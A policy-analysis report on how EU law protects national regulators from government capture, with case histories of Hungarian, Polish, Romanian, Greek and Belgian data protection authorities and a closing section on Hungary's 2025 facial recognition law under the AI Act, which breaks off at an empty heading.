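A captured AI enforcement authority is one of the channels between its member state and the EU. Rights bodies now request documents through it, and the AI Office has to inform it before inspecting a company. Gibson's theory suggests that a government will defend its control of such channels harder than any particular AI system, and that the most useful backstops let complainants bypass them.

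Outsiders also tend to step in when their own interests are at stake, such as when a bad certificate affects hospitals abroad. People in the offending country who lose benefits would probably need a scandal to get outside help.

The comparison has limits because Gibson looked closely at only two provinces and the EU has no power like Kirchner's to remove a government.

### Independence on paper and in practice

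Some regulators resist political pressure better than others, and researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the law. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) distinguishes formal independence, which the law grants, from actual independence in daily work. It measures formal independence by features such as the head's term of office, the rules on dismissal and the source of the budget. It measures actual independence by factors such as how often the regulator and politicians are in contact, whether appointments are partisan and how many people move between politics and the regulator.

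Formal and actual independence were only weakly related across 16 Western European regulators. A one-point rise in formal independence was associated with a 0.37-point rise in actual independence, with a standard error of 0.43, and formal independence accounted for about 5% of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator seemed more independent in practice than on paper, and the Dutch telecoms regulator seemed less so. With so few cases, the margin of error is wide enough to include a strong positive effect, so the result doesn't show that the law is useless.

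Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied regulators in seven sectors across 17 Western European countries. They treated the turnover of agency heads, and how often a head left within six months of a change of government, as signs of political control. They found that formal independence mattered, as did the rule of law and the number of veto players, meaning people or parties who must agree before politicians can reward or punish a regulator.

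Those signs would mislead in a country like Orbán's Hungary. A party that governs for 16 years has little need to replace the heads it appointed, so a loyal head can stay for a decade and look independent.

Both studies also cover established democracies. Backsliding removes the conditions that Hanretty and Koop found helpful, because a party with a two-thirds majority and friendly judges faces hardly any veto players. The same legal guarantee would therefore protect a regulator less in a backsliding state than in Sweden.

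Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. An agency's age, its membership of European networks and veto players also mattered. These findings are discouraging for new AI authorities, but somewhat less so for data protection authorities, which are mostly older and work together on a European board.

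Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. An authority with every legal power over a system the police use has little control over it if only the police know how it works.

Still, politicians sometimes try to take back powers they gave to independent regulators, a process Rangoni (2022) examines in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*. They would be unlikely to try if formal independence made no difference.

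### Members as a check on the centre

All these theories assume that the centre wants to uphold the rules and the member doesn't. American legal scholars have also studied the reverse. In 2009, Jessica Bulman-Pozen and Heather Gerken used the term "uncooperative federalism" for states that use their role in running federal programmes to resist federal policy. Such a state has staff and local knowledge that the central government lacks, so if it delays or refuses, the centre may struggle to replace it.

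By this reasoning, national enforcement of AI rules is a safeguard. If a future Commission pressed national authorities to ignore an abusive border-surveillance system, a Finnish authority could still open a case. But a captured authority uses the same freedom to protect its own government, and any body that could overrule it could also overrule the Finnish one.

Gibson's account of Oaxaca shows how such a power can go wrong. Mexican governors could remove municipal authorities in cases of disorder, with the state legislature's approval. The governor of Oaxaca controlled the legislature and used the power in 140 of 570 municipalities over five years. Opposition parties lost several of the towns they had won.

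Evidence is mixed on whether lower levels of government restrain a backsliding national government. Julian Michel found that in 84 democracies between 1990 and 2021, oversight of the national executive increased after opposition parties gained ground in regional or local elections, even when federal countries were excluded. *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026) argues only that federalism complicates power grabs without stopping them. Federalism helps little where lower governments depend on central money or where the courts are captured. *Democratic backsliding in federal states* finds that it offers almost no protection, partly because the same party often governs at both levels.

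The EU may be better placed than most federations in this respect. Its members raise most of their own taxes, and no single party governs both in Brussels and in most national capitals.

### When punishment deters

A government may also break the rules simply because it pays. Suppose that it gains B each month from a breach. After T months the breach ends, and with probability p the government pays a fine, F. The fine deters only if the expected cost is greater than the total gain:

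p × F > B × T

The following numbers are invented. A system that illegally identifies protesters is worth €2 million a month to the government in political advantage, and the chance of a fine is 50%. The next election is 30 months away. The government ignores anything that would happen after the election, because a different government may then have to pay the fine.

| Months until remedy | Fine | Gain before remedy or election | Expected fine before election | Does the breach pay? |
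|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | €60m | €60m | €0 | Yes |
| 36 | €600m | €60m | €0 | Yes |
| 24 | €60m | €48m | €30m | Yes |
| 24 | €120m | €48m | €60m | No |
| 12 | €60m | €24m | €30m | No |

If the remedy takes 36 months, only speeding it up helps, because even a tenfold larger fine would come after the election and achieve nothing. Once the remedy comes before the election, halving the delay has the same effect as doubling the fine, so the better choice is whichever is easier. Fines often have a legal ceiling, and ministries may be exempt from them. A faster remedy also ends the breach sooner, even if it fails to deter.

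Faster enforcement and larger fines don't help if a government benefits from the breach soon enough. If it switches the AI system on ten months before an election, a remedy that takes 12 months comes too late, whatever the fine. Real cases can easily take longer than a year, as the one over Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office did. Only a requirement for approval in advance, or an emergency order within weeks, would make a difference.

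The chance of punishment matters as much as the delay, and a government can reduce that chance by controlling the evidence. In the example, if the remedy takes 12 months and the chance of punishment is 50%, the fine must exceed €48 million to deter. If capturing the regulator cuts the chance to 10%, the fine must exceed €240 million.

A government is not a single calculating actor, as the model assumes. The interior ministry may benefit from a breach while the finance ministry pays the fine, and the official who bought the software may have considered neither the benefit nor the fine. Withholding money from the interior ministry's own projects might therefore deter breaches more than a larger fine on the general budget.

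It also leaves out reputation. A finding of illegal surveillance can embarrass a government long before it pays anything, which makes a breach more damaging to the government. The Commission's reputation matters too. Scheppele suggests that recommendations stop affecting persistent offenders once governments see that nothing happens to those who ignore them. Each case the Commission drops may therefore make its next threat less believable.

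A fine can help a government if voters reward it for defying Brussels. Waters notes that an overly active Commission risks feeding hostility to the EU. The evidence from Hungary is mixed. Fidesz won 54% of the vote in 2022, after more than a decade of disputes with the EU, but only 37% in 2026, according to *Breaking the Spell*.

### Which predictions the evidence can test

Data protection authorities are the best test of how much legal independence matters, because the same strict EU standard applies to them in countries with very different politics. If the law matters most, they should resist pressure about equally well everywhere, but if Hanretty and Koop are right, they should do worse where courts are weak and one party controls everything.

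The timing of EU action against Hungary is a weaker test of the equilibrium theory. The EU became more assertive after Fidesz and the EPP split, as the theory predicts. But it had also just adopted its conditionality rules, and *Efforts to Disrupt the Authoritarian Equilibrium within the EU* (2021) treats both events as possible causes of a change. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine followed in 2022 and made Orbán's vetoes much more damaging to other governments. The records of courts and regulators can't show whether emigration weakened the opposition.

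Uncooperative federalism is easier to test in the United States, where states have enforced federal rules for decades under presidents they opposed.

Court cases and frozen funds can show whether governments gave way sooner to quick remedies than to large but late ones. They are less useful for measuring overall deterrence, because a government that decides not to break the rules leaves no case to study.

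## Case histories of data protection authorities under political pressure

Data protection authorities have supervised European governments for decades. The AI Act requires supervisors of police and border AI to have the same legal independence as these authorities, so the authorities' record gives a rough idea of what those supervisors will do under government pressure. Hungary has the best-documented case.

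### How Hungary removed its commissioner

András Jóri began a six-year term as Hungary's data protection commissioner in September 2008. He was a parliamentary ombudsman who could examine how public bodies used personal data, after a complaint or on his own initiative. Parliament could remove him only by a two-thirds vote and on narrow grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a false declaration of assets.

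Fidesz came to power in Hungary in 2010 and was soon in dispute with the data protection commissioner, András Jóri. In 2011 the government mailed a questionnaire on social policy to millions of citizens. Jóri found that a barcode on each form could link the answers to a name, and he ordered the data destroyed.

Fidesz had the votes to dismiss Jóri but no legal ground, so Parliament abolished his office. A new constitution took effect on 1 January 2012, and its transitional provisions ended his term almost three years early. The National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (NAIH, its Hungarian initials) opened the same day. On the prime minister's proposal, the president appointed Attila Péterfalvi to lead it for nine years.

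Jóri (2026) describes himself in *Az adatvédelmi biztos végnapjai* as Hungary's last data protection commissioner. The government said it wanted to replace the ombudsman with an authority that had stronger formal powers. Many EU countries have such an authority, and Péterfalvi, who had been commissioner from 2001 to 2006, was well qualified to run one. The timing looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove that Jóri lost his job because of the questionnaire.

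### Prior compliance

The European Commission responded within three weeks, in a letter dated 17 January 2012. It objected to Jóri's removal, to a lack of consultation with him on the new law (a complaint it later dropped), and to rules that made the new head too easy to dismiss. Hungary rewrote the dismissal rules by 7 April but would not give way on Jóri's removal, and in June the Commission took it to the EU Court of Justice.

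The government gave up little by conceding on dismissals, because by then it had chosen the head of the authority, and the new rules made it harder for any later government to remove him.

In court, Hungary argued that EU law protects how an authority works, not who leads it, so a change of leader didn't matter as long as nobody gave the new authority instructions. Its shrewder argument was that the hope of a second term can make a regulator obedient just as the fear of losing office can, yet nobody thought that EU law banned reappointment.

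In *Commission v Hungary* (Case C-288/12), the European Court of Justice rejected Hungary's defence on 8 April 2014. The Court accepted that a ban on instructions is essential but held that it isn't enough, because influence can be indirect. An authority that fears for its future may work out what the government wants and do it unasked, which the Court called "prior compliance". If a state could end a term early whenever it reorganised the office, every authority would work under that threat from its first day. A state may therefore change how the authority is organised, but it must let the incumbent finish the term.

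Hungary had stressed the differences between the two bodies, and NAIH still wrote in its *Annual Report 2021* (2022) that there had been no legal succession. The Court focused instead on their work, noting that both had essentially the same tasks and that the new body had taken over the old one's files. The Court did not answer the point about reappointment, and that omission remains a weakness in its reasoning.

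The idea of prior compliance is useful because the Commission has to show only that the law exposes the authority to pressure, not that a ministry intervened. The Court had developed this approach in cases against Germany and Austria, neither of which was accused of backsliding.

| Judgment | What the state had done | What the Court objected to | Could the state put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2010 | Let state governments oversee the authorities that supervised private companies | The mere risk of political influence on decisions | Yes, by ending the oversight |
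| Austria, 2012 | Placed the authority's office inside the Federal Chancellery | Indirect influence, despite a ban on instructions | Yes, by separating the two |
| Hungary, 2014 | Ended the commissioner's term 33 months early | The threat of early removal | Only by giving Jóri his post back, or compensating him |

A new law could repair the badly designed structures in Germany and Austria at any time. Hungary's breach was a single event, and the disputed term of office kept running out while the case was in court.

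### What the ruling restored

The judgment came 27 months after Jóri left office, when less than six months of his term remained. Hungary had argued that it could not comply, because reinstating Jóri would mean removing Péterfalvi early, the same kind of breach the Commission was alleging. The Court left that question for later, because in an infringement procedure it declares that a state has broken the law, and the state then has to work out how to comply.

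The Court also refused Hungary's request to declare Péterfalvi's position unaffected, but it did not order his removal. Hungary eventually apologised to Jóri and compensated him, and Péterfalvi stayed in office.

The judges ruled on how the old commissioner left, not on whether the new authority was independent, and they called the quality of the new Hungarian law irrelevant to the case. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, overstated the ruling in 2023 when she told Péterfalvi that a court had found that his authority's independence could not be guaranteed.

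The judgment set a useful precedent, because any government that now removes a data protection head by reorganising the office knows it will probably lose in court. It was not an effective backstop for Hungarians in 2012, though, since the government got the supervisor it wanted and only had to apologise and make a payment. Unless a court can suspend a dismissal immediately, its ruling will usually come too late to keep the official in office.

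### The Pegasus inquiry

In July 2021, an international group of journalists reported that the Hungarian state had used Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that takes over a person's phone. The apparent targets included journalists, lawyers and the owner of a large independent media company. Péterfalvi's authority opened an inquiry on its own initiative in August and reported in February 2022 that it had found no unlawful use.

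A year later, Péterfalvi defended this conclusion to visiting members of the European Parliament, according to the Parliament's *Mission report following the mission to Hungary* (2023). He said that his staff had checked everyone named in the press and examined a sample of 93 or 95 cases (he couldn't remember which). They had seen complete files, including the security services' original requests, and in each case had asked what the threat was and whether the services could have got the information by less intrusive means. He denied press reports that the check had been merely formal.

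Outsiders can't test any of this because the full findings will stay classified until the end of 2050, according to Direkt36's *What happened in Hungary since the Pegasus spyware revelations*. Péterfalvi said he had not classified anything himself.

Zoltán Varga, the media owner, said that the authority had never contacted him. Szabolcs Panyi, a Direkt36 journalist and another target, said he knew of no inquiry in which the authority had criticised Orbán's government. He also pointed out that nobody had charged him with anything. If the suspicions had been sound, he said, "I should be in jail instead of talking to you."

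The lack of charges is weaker evidence of abuse than it seems, since intelligence services often watch people to prevent something rather than to prosecute them. It is stronger evidence when the targets are reporters and a publisher. Jeroen Lenaers, who led the visit, asked whether any of the roughly 95 people had been accused of an offence, but the summary doesn't record an answer.

It is also unclear who had approved the surveillance. The Budapest Times reported that the authority had looked at permits from the justice ministry. In the Parliament's summary, Péterfalvi appears to say that judges had authorised the surveillance of people on the press list, though the summary is rough in places and may have garbled his words. The difference matters because in 't Veld understood that the authority had no right to examine cases a judge had approved.

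The sample can't settle the dispute because it was not random and critics doubt that the authority judged the cases correctly. If the authority had picked 95 cases at random and judged each one correctly, finding none unlawful would be strong evidence that few cases were unlawful. Even if only 5% were unlawful, the chance of a clean result would be under 1% (0.95⁹⁵ ≈ 0.008).

Péterfalvi's best defence is probably that he applied the law he had. EU data protection law doesn't cover national security services, although Hungary applies similar rules to them by choice. Hungarian law lets a minister approve surveillance for national security, a term that in 't Veld complained was broad enough to justify almost anything. The European Court of Human Rights had already found in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) that this law lacked adequate safeguards. An inspector could therefore find the right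 signature and a stated threat in every file, and truthfully report that the surveillance was lawful.

The authority had asked for better rules and a say in the government's wiretaps, which suggests it was not completely compliant. Lenaers noted that it had proposed an independent body to control surveillance and that the government had refused. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU, 2024) wrote that a 2017 draft reform would have given the authority a part in approving surveillance, but it had no resulting legislation to report as of January 2024. Péterfalvi did say that a change in July 2018 had let the authority open inquiries into the services on its own initiative.

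Péterfalvi told the MEPs that he had seen no sign of illegality, that he would not use the word "victims", and that he had brought in law enforcement over the disclosure of information about the spyware. He could instead have written that the surveillance complied with Hungarian law but that the law was inadequate. His conclusion was very convenient for the government, whether he reached it through pressure, prior compliance or sincere belief.

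Other checks in Hungary also failed. Zoltán Sas, the opposition chair of parliament's national security committee, said the committee could confirm only that permits existed and deadlines had been met, because the governing majority voted down a deeper inquiry. Prosecutors closed their own case in June 2022. The European Data Protection Board can overrule national authorities in some cross-border disputes, but it had no power over a domestic inquiry into secret services. EU data protection law and the AI Act do, however, apply to police use of AI, as in the facial recognition dispute that also involves Hungary's data protection authority.

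### One Polish authority under two heads

Poland offers something close to an experiment, because two heads of the same authority dealt with the same facts.

In spring 2020 Poland's PiS government wanted to hold the May presidential election entirely by post because of the pandemic. On 16 April, before the law allowing this was in force, the prime minister ordered Poczta Polska, the state-owned post office, to start preparing. Six days later the minister for digital affairs gave it a DVD with the names, addresses and national identity numbers of about 30 million people, nearly 80% of the population. The vote didn't take place as planned, and the post office destroyed the data in the second half of May.

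Many citizens complained to the Personal Data Protection Office (UODO), then led by Jan Nowak. Nowak considered the complaints unfounded, as UODO later acknowledged in *Administrative fines for GDPR infringement during correspondence elections in 2020* (2025).

The national ombudsman, the Commissioner for Human Rights, went directly to the administrative courts. In September 2020 a Warsaw court held that the prime minister's order had no legal basis and grossly infringed the law. In February 2021 the same court ruled against the minister's transfer of the data. Both rulings came while PiS was in government, and the Supreme Administrative Court confirmed them in 2024, after PiS had lost power.

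By then Nowak's term had expired and the new parliament had chosen Mirosław Wróblewski, a lawyer from the ombudsman's office. A court had overturned Nowak's refusal to open proceedings on one citizen's complaint, and UODO had appealed. Wróblewski dropped that appeal in March 2024 (UODO, *The President of the Polish SA withdraws a cassation appeal*) and planned to drop several similar ones. He then opened his own case, and in March 2025 he fined the post office about PLN 27 million (€6.4 million) and the minister PLN 100,000, the most Polish law allows for a public body.

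On 5 March 2026, the Warsaw court annulled the fine on the post office, a setback for an authority that had seemed to recover from capture once it had a new head. According to UODO's *The Voivodeship Administrative Court in Warsaw overturns the Personal Data Protection Office's* (2026), the judges reasoned that the prime minister's order was binding until a court declared it invalid four years later. The post office could have challenged the order but had to carry it out in the meantime, so it had a legal basis for using the data. The judgment did not affect the minister's fine, which the ministry had already paid.

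Wróblewski has appealed. In *The President of the Personal Data Protection Office appealed against the judgment* (2026), UODO argues that an order addressed to one company can't replace the legislation that EU law requires as a basis for using personal data. It adds that the post office had its own doubts about the order and could have asked the prime minister to reconsider. A court in Poznań dismissed a separate claim for damages after two years, and the claimant, a lawyer, describes his appeal in przybecki.pl's *Court battle for compensation and apology from the Polish Post Office*.

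The 2026 judgment makes the fine weaker evidence that Nowak was captured. His office had argued in court that the prime minister's order was in force at the time and so gave the post office a legal basis for obtaining the data. The Warsaw judges accepted much the same argument. His view of the post office's legal position was therefore at least defensible, though the final rulings of 2024 went against him on the minister's legal position.

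The better evidence against Nowak is that he refused to open an investigation in at least one case and defended the refusal in court. Whatever he thought of the law, a transfer of the whole adult population's data for an election that had no legal basis deserved an investigation.

The difference between the two heads may also have other explanations. Wróblewski decided after the Supreme Administrative Court had ruled, and UODO gave the ruling as its reason for dropping the appeal. Nowak might have had to back down too. It was also safe to investigate PiS by 2025, and nobody knows how Wróblewski would have acted in 2020. He has been strict with private companies as well. UODO imposed a record PLN 64.3 million in fines in 2025, according to WBJ's *In ‘25 UODO imposed PLN 64.3 mln for GDPR violations* (2026). The post office accounted for over two-fifths of the total, but a large bank was also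 fined.

The Polish complainants relied on an ombudsman whom PiS had not chosen and on judges still willing to rule against a serving prime minister. No EU institution rescued them, and even with this domestic help, the first judgment came four months after the data was destroyed.

### Pressure in other countries

Romania's authority faced the opposite accusation, that it had used its powers against critics. In November 2018 RISE Project, a group of investigative journalists, published material linking Liviu Dragnea, the leader of the governing party, to a construction company under investigation for fraud with EU funds. Within days the authority demanded to know how the journalists had obtained the personal data they published, and warned of fines of up to €20 million.

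The authority replied that it was handling a complaint. That answer is partly fair, because people named in the press have data protection rights that an authority can't ignore. But it didn't need to ask about sources to weigh those rights against press freedom. Within days, the European Commission publicly reminded Romania that data protection law must not be used to put pressure on journalists. This was only a statement, but it came far sooner than a judgment could have.

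In early 2026, the Hungarian authority, NAIH, issued a report accusing the publisher of the investigative news site Átlátszó of failing to cooperate with a data protection inquiry (*Jelentése az atlatszo.hu Közhasznú Nonprofit Kft. együttműködési kötelezettségének nem teljesítése miatt*, 2026). A member of the public had complained about their data on Kimittud, the publisher's website for freedom of information requests. The complaint may well have been justified, but here too it is unclear whether the authority was harassing the publisher or doing routine work. To tell, one would need to know how it treats similar complaints about publishers friendly to the government.

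In Greece, the authority that protects the privacy of communications clashed with the government over spyware and wiretaps. It is separate from the country's data protection authority, and its independence comes from the Greek constitution rather than EU law. In 2021 parliament barred it from telling people that the intelligence service had tapped them for national security reasons. In January 2023 the country's top prosecutor declared that it had no right to check telecoms companies' records for such taps. Its president, the retired judge Christos Rammos, continued anyway and gave his findings to the leader of the opposition, who said they included the tapping of a serving minister.

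That September, shortly before the authority was due to decide on a fine for the intelligence service, parliament replaced several of its members. The government said their terms had expired, while the opposition said the vote had fallen short of the required majority. The government has always denied using the spyware, and a prosecutor cleared the state's services in 2024. But in the same year, Greece's highest administrative court found the 2021 ban on notifying people unconstitutional.

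The Greek case suggests that a stubborn head can keep an authority working after its powers come under attack. It also shows that boards are vulnerable, because a government that can change the majority does not need to remove the president.

Disputes over independence also arise in stable democracies. In June 2021 the Commission opened an infringement procedure against Belgium because some members of its data protection authority were too close to the government. One of them, Frank Robben, ran state platforms for social security and health data, which the authority was supposed to supervise. Robben's defenders valued his expertise, and a small country has few people who understand such systems. He left in early 2022, before the case reached the Court.

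The Commission's procedure succeeded in Belgium in about eight months, after failing to achieve the same result in Hungary in 27. The law was no stronger in the Belgian case, but Belgium's government had little reason to fight for one board member. Infringement procedures seem to work fastest when the government has little at stake.

### When fixed terms protect the wrong person

The rule against removing the head of a data protection authority before the end of their term, which should have kept Jóri in office, now protects Péterfalvi. Péterfalvi's first nine-year term ended in 2020 and he stayed on, so a second full term would last until the end of 2029. In that case, Péter Magyar's government, which replaced Orbán's in May 2026, would have to work with him for most of its own term.

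Since the change of government, the authority has taken a firmer line with people close to Fidesz. In July it took up a complaint against the office of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Magyar had told to resign. Sulyok had sought advice from the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional experts, and his office wouldn't disclose his request. The authority's preliminary view was that everything about his possible resignation was the public's business, according to hvg.hu's *A NAIH szerint a nyilvánosságra tartozik, hogy Sulyok Tamás mit kért* (2026).

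In October, Hungary's data protection authority found that Fidesz had broken nearly every principle of EU data protection law by compiling a list of staff at the new office for recovering state assets. The party replied that its only concern was to restore freedom and the rule of law (Diószegi-Horváth, 2026, *A Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság szerint a GDPR szinte valamennyi alapelvét*).

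The new ministers seem content with the authority. In September the technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, referred to it a case about Gondosóra, a state programme that gives older people emergency alarms. He said that Fidesz activists had used the programme's data to visit people over 78. In *Tanács Zoltán*, Ancsy (2026) quotes him calling for an inquiry by the "independent" authority.

These events are consistent with two opposite explanations. Péterfalvi's authority may have been independent all along and now be receiving better-founded complaints, or it may comply in advance with whoever governs, which would fit the Court's 2014 theory rather well. Each of these matters was a problem for Fidesz or its allies, so none of them shows which explanation is right. A finding against one of Magyar's own ministries would be much better evidence of independence.

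Magyar promised on election night to replace senior officeholders in line with the rule of law. Wahl reports that the constitutional amendment of July 2026, which removed the president, also shortened the terms of various other officeholders. A month earlier, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, had published criteria for replacing officeholders lawfully, based on international and EU law. Its detailed proposals covered the president, the head of the supreme court and the constitutional judges, but not the data protection authority.

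Ending the term of the authority's head early is a harder case than ending the president's, because EU law expressly protects the term of a data protection head but barely regulates how long a head of state serves. If parliament cut Péterfalvi's term by amending the constitution, it would repeat what Fidesz did to Jóri, and the Court has already held that a state can't rely on its constitution to excuse a breach of EU law.

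Supporters of quick replacement say that a guarantee of independence shouldn't protect people whom a government installed to prevent independent scrutiny. The argument is strong when the appointment was part of the capture. Péterfalvi took a post that Hungary had vacated illegally, although his second term weakens that point. Leaving loyal appointees in place would also reward Fidesz for acting first and encourage other governments to fill every post before they lose power.

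Every new government can claim that the last one captured the regulators. PiS said much the same about Poland's judges. A government with a two-thirds majority can also write any removal into the constitution, as Fidesz did in 2011 and Magyar's party did in 2026. According to Wahl's summary, the legal scholar Gábor Spuller thinks the Commission should judge Hungary by whether it rebuilds independent institutions on transparent foundations, not only by whether the old violations stop. By that test, replacing a captured head with one friendly to the new government would be no improvement.

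A government that takes the rule seriously can still investigate the incumbent for serious misconduct, which is a lawful ground for dismissal if an independent court reviews the evidence. Writing a report that suited Orbán would hardly qualify unless someone could show that Péterfalvi knew it was false, and the files that might show this are classified. Magyar's government could look into declassifying them, which would probably do more to settle the argument about Péterfalvi than any change to his term.

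The government could also negotiate a resignation, though an offer backed by threats is another form of pressure. Or it could wait for the current head's term to end, change the appointment procedure to give the opposition a say in choosing the next one, and meanwhile give complainants other ways to pursue their cases. In Poland, the ombudsman and the courts provided such an alternative while UODO did nothing.

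Poland avoided the problem at UODO mostly by luck, because Nowak's four-year term ended in the year that PiS lost power. Short terms make a captured authority easier to recover but also make it easier to capture. Long terms only delay a hostile government, by at most their own length, and Fidesz governed for 16 years, long enough to fill a nine-year post twice.

### What these cases can prove

Hungary's case alone shows that a legal guarantee of complete independence doesn't ensure that an authority will hold its government to account. Case histories can also show the order of events and how long each remedy took, which matters for judging backstops. They can't show how often authorities give in to pressure, because nobody has counted the times they resisted.

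The known cases are also unrepresentative. Jóri's is famous because Fidesz removed him openly and the Commission sued. If he had quietly dropped the questionnaire inquiry in 2011, he might have kept his post, and there would have been no judgment to study. The Pegasus inquiry drew attention only because somebody leaked a list of phone numbers. Clumsy interference and dramatic conflicts are therefore easier to find than successful interference or an authority that has done its job for 20 years without trouble.

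Researchers also study Hungary and Poland because the two countries were backsliding, and if they look for failures there, they will find some. Belgium helps correct for this bias, because anyone who saw only the Commission's letter might have mistaken it for a case of political capture.

On balance, the cases suggest that the same legal guarantee protects an authority less where one party controls everything. Romania and Greece complicate this pattern. Both had real opposition parties and regular changes of government, yet governments or their allies still appear to have benefited from pressure on a regulator or by one.

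A handful of cases also cannot separate the effect of the law from the character of the authority's head. In Poland, the head, the government and the state of the case law all changed within a few months. Hungary offers a clearer comparison because the government changed while the authority's head, Péterfalvi, stayed, at least at first. If the authority's treatment of the state changes under him, political incentives are a likelier explanation than his personal convictions. Four months of mostly preliminary findings are not enough to judge this, but by the end of his term there should be several years of decisions about two very different governments.

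## Hungary's facial recognition law, the first case under the AI Act

In March 2025, six weeks after the AI Act's first bans took effect, Hungary's parliament allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people suspected of any infraction, the country's category for minor offences. It also made attending a banned LGBTQ rights march an infraction. In *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, ECNL, a European nonprofit that campaigned against the changes, calls the resulting dispute the "first real test" of the Act. This may be the first case under the Act, but no authority or court is known to have ruled on whether Hungary broke it.

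### Three laws amended in two days

In February 2025, Viktor Orbán warned the organisers of Budapest Pride not to bother preparing for that year's march. On the morning of 17 March, six sponsors from Fidesz and its ally KDNP proposed a bill that would give the warning legal force (Selmeczi, Juhász and colleagues, 2025, *A gyülekezési jogról szóló 2018. évi LV. törvénynek a gyermekek védelmével összefüggő*). Parliament passed the bill the next day without public consultation, and the new rules applied from 15 April, according to a notice from the Hungarian courts (birosag.hu, 2025, *2025 áprilisban hatályba lépő jogszabályok*).

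| Law | What changed |
|---|---|
| Assembly Act | New Section 13/A bans any assembly that breaches a 2021 rule against showing or promoting homosexuality or gender change to minors |
| Infractions Act | Organising such an assembly, or staying after a police warning, becomes an infraction, and facial recognition becomes available for every infraction |
| Facial Image Analysis Act | The police may search the national face register for any infraction, instead of only those punishable by detention |

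Hungary had allowed facial recognition in criminal investigations since 2015, and for infractions punishable by detention since 2024. The 2025 change extended it to much less serious conduct, so the police could now use it to identify jaywalkers. That April, parliament also amended the constitution so that children's right to moral development outranks every other right except the right to life (ILGA-Europe, *Annual Review 2026 Hungary*, 2026).

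The government justified the law as child protection, and the president's office, Sándor Palace, defended it on the same grounds. According to the bill's explanatory notes, Hungary should allow only assemblies that respect children's physical, mental and moral development. The notes add that people who came in good faith could avoid a fine by leaving once the police had told them the assembly was banned. The notes say little about facial recognition except that the police could now use it to identify infraction suspects, and they don't mention the AI Act.

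### From a camera to a fine

The police film almost all demonstrations in Hungary, and at large ones they may also use drones, vehicles and cameras along the route, according to the *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur*. Three rights groups, Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, sent the submission to a UN expert in November 2025.

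Suppose the police film a woman at a banned march and don't know who she is. An officer opens an infraction procedure against an unknown suspect and sends a still image of her face to the national facial recognition system. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes the next steps in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the prohibition of real-time remote*. The software converts the image into a template, a mathematical description of the face. It compares the template with a register of others made from passports, identity cards, driving licences, and some criminal and asylum records, and returns codes for the five closest matches. The officer uses the codes to request the photographs from government databases and decides which one, if any, shows the woman.

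Unless the register holds several pictures of the same person, at least four of the five matches must be wrong. Under the standard procedure, which is used in criminal investigations, for example, two experts from the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences must independently agree on a match. The automated procedure for infractions omits this review, so a criminal suspect may get a more careful check than someone accused of an infraction. It is also unclear who runs the system. EDRi says it belongs to the institute, which it describes as independent of the police, but the three groups name the Ministry of Energy as the operator.

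The fine can reach about €500. If the woman doesn't pay within 30 days, the tax authority can collect it even while she appeals, and she can't choose community service or detention instead. The state spends the proceeds on child protection. Covering her face would have been riskier, because that is a crime at any demonstration and carries up to a year in prison.

Between March and July 2025, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU) asked the authorities for the software's name, accuracy, speed and capacity, but they refused to provide these details. Police bodies replied that they kept no figures on wrongful identifications. When asked how they would handle thousands of people identified at once, the authorities cited only a rule that related cases "may be merged".

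### Is it real-time identification?

Article 5 of the AI Act bans real-time identification by the police, and its exceptions don't cover minor offences. If Hungary's system works in real time, using it at a march was therefore illegal from the start. If it works retrospectively, it is only a high-risk system, and the main duties for high-risk systems may not apply to it until August 2030.

Even those duties might change little, because Hungary's police would probably rely on an exemption. Article 26 will require permission from a court or an independent authority for some retrospective searches, but not for the first identification of a possible suspect when objective facts link that person to the offence.

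Under the Act, identification is real-time if capturing the image, comparing it and identifying the person "all occur without a significant delay", and the definition also covers "limited short delays". Under the Commission's guidelines, a delay is significant "at least when the person is likely to have left the place". By that test, a match made ten minutes after filming during a three-hour march would be real-time, but one made the next morning would not.

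*New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, by the civil-society lawyers Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, argues that Hungary's system falls on the illegal side of this line. It points out that the police can open an infraction procedure on the spot and, as far as the lawyers know, connect directly to the register during a demonstration. An officer could therefore identify a marcher during the march. The paper adds that the AI Act's ban exists partly because people may stay away from protests if they expect the police to identify them, an effect the Hungarian law was evidently meant to have.

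The opposite reading is that the system identifies people retrospectively, because the software compares still images one at a time and doesn't scan live video. The police must also open a procedure first, and an officer must choose between the candidate matches. These steps take time, and the picture exists before the search begins, which fits the Act's description of retrospective identification as using material generated beforehand.

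That last point would exclude every system from the definition, because even the fastest has to capture a face before comparing it. The use of still images doesn't settle the matter either, since the test in the guidelines is whether the person is likely to have left, regardless of the image format. The civil-society lawyers' interpretation seems better.

Their evidence is weaker. EDRi acknowledges that its account of on-the-spot use rests on assumptions, which it had asked the police to confirm. It also argues that the law is unlawful because it doesn't rule out real-time searches. But Article 5 bans a use, and a law that doesn't rule out that use isn't evidence that it happened. Proving a breach would require knowing when the police took a picture, when they sent it and when the matches came back. The system's logs could probably show this quickly, but the Hungarian state holds them.

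The two sides could also disagree about whether the ban covers infractions, since it concerns police work on "criminal offences". The lawyers have a strong argument that it does. In a case about penalty points for drivers, the EU Court of Justice considered the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as its classification in national law. Hungary's data protection law treats work on infractions as law enforcement, and organising a banned assembly is a crime in Hungary. If national classification alone decided whether the ban applied, a government could avoid the ban by reclassifying offences.

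In practice, the government classified its own system first. A government that considers its system retrospective doesn't have to send the Commission a law permitting real-time use, so it can avoid the safeguards for real-time identification without asking anyone to confirm the classification.

### The marches in Budapest and Pécs

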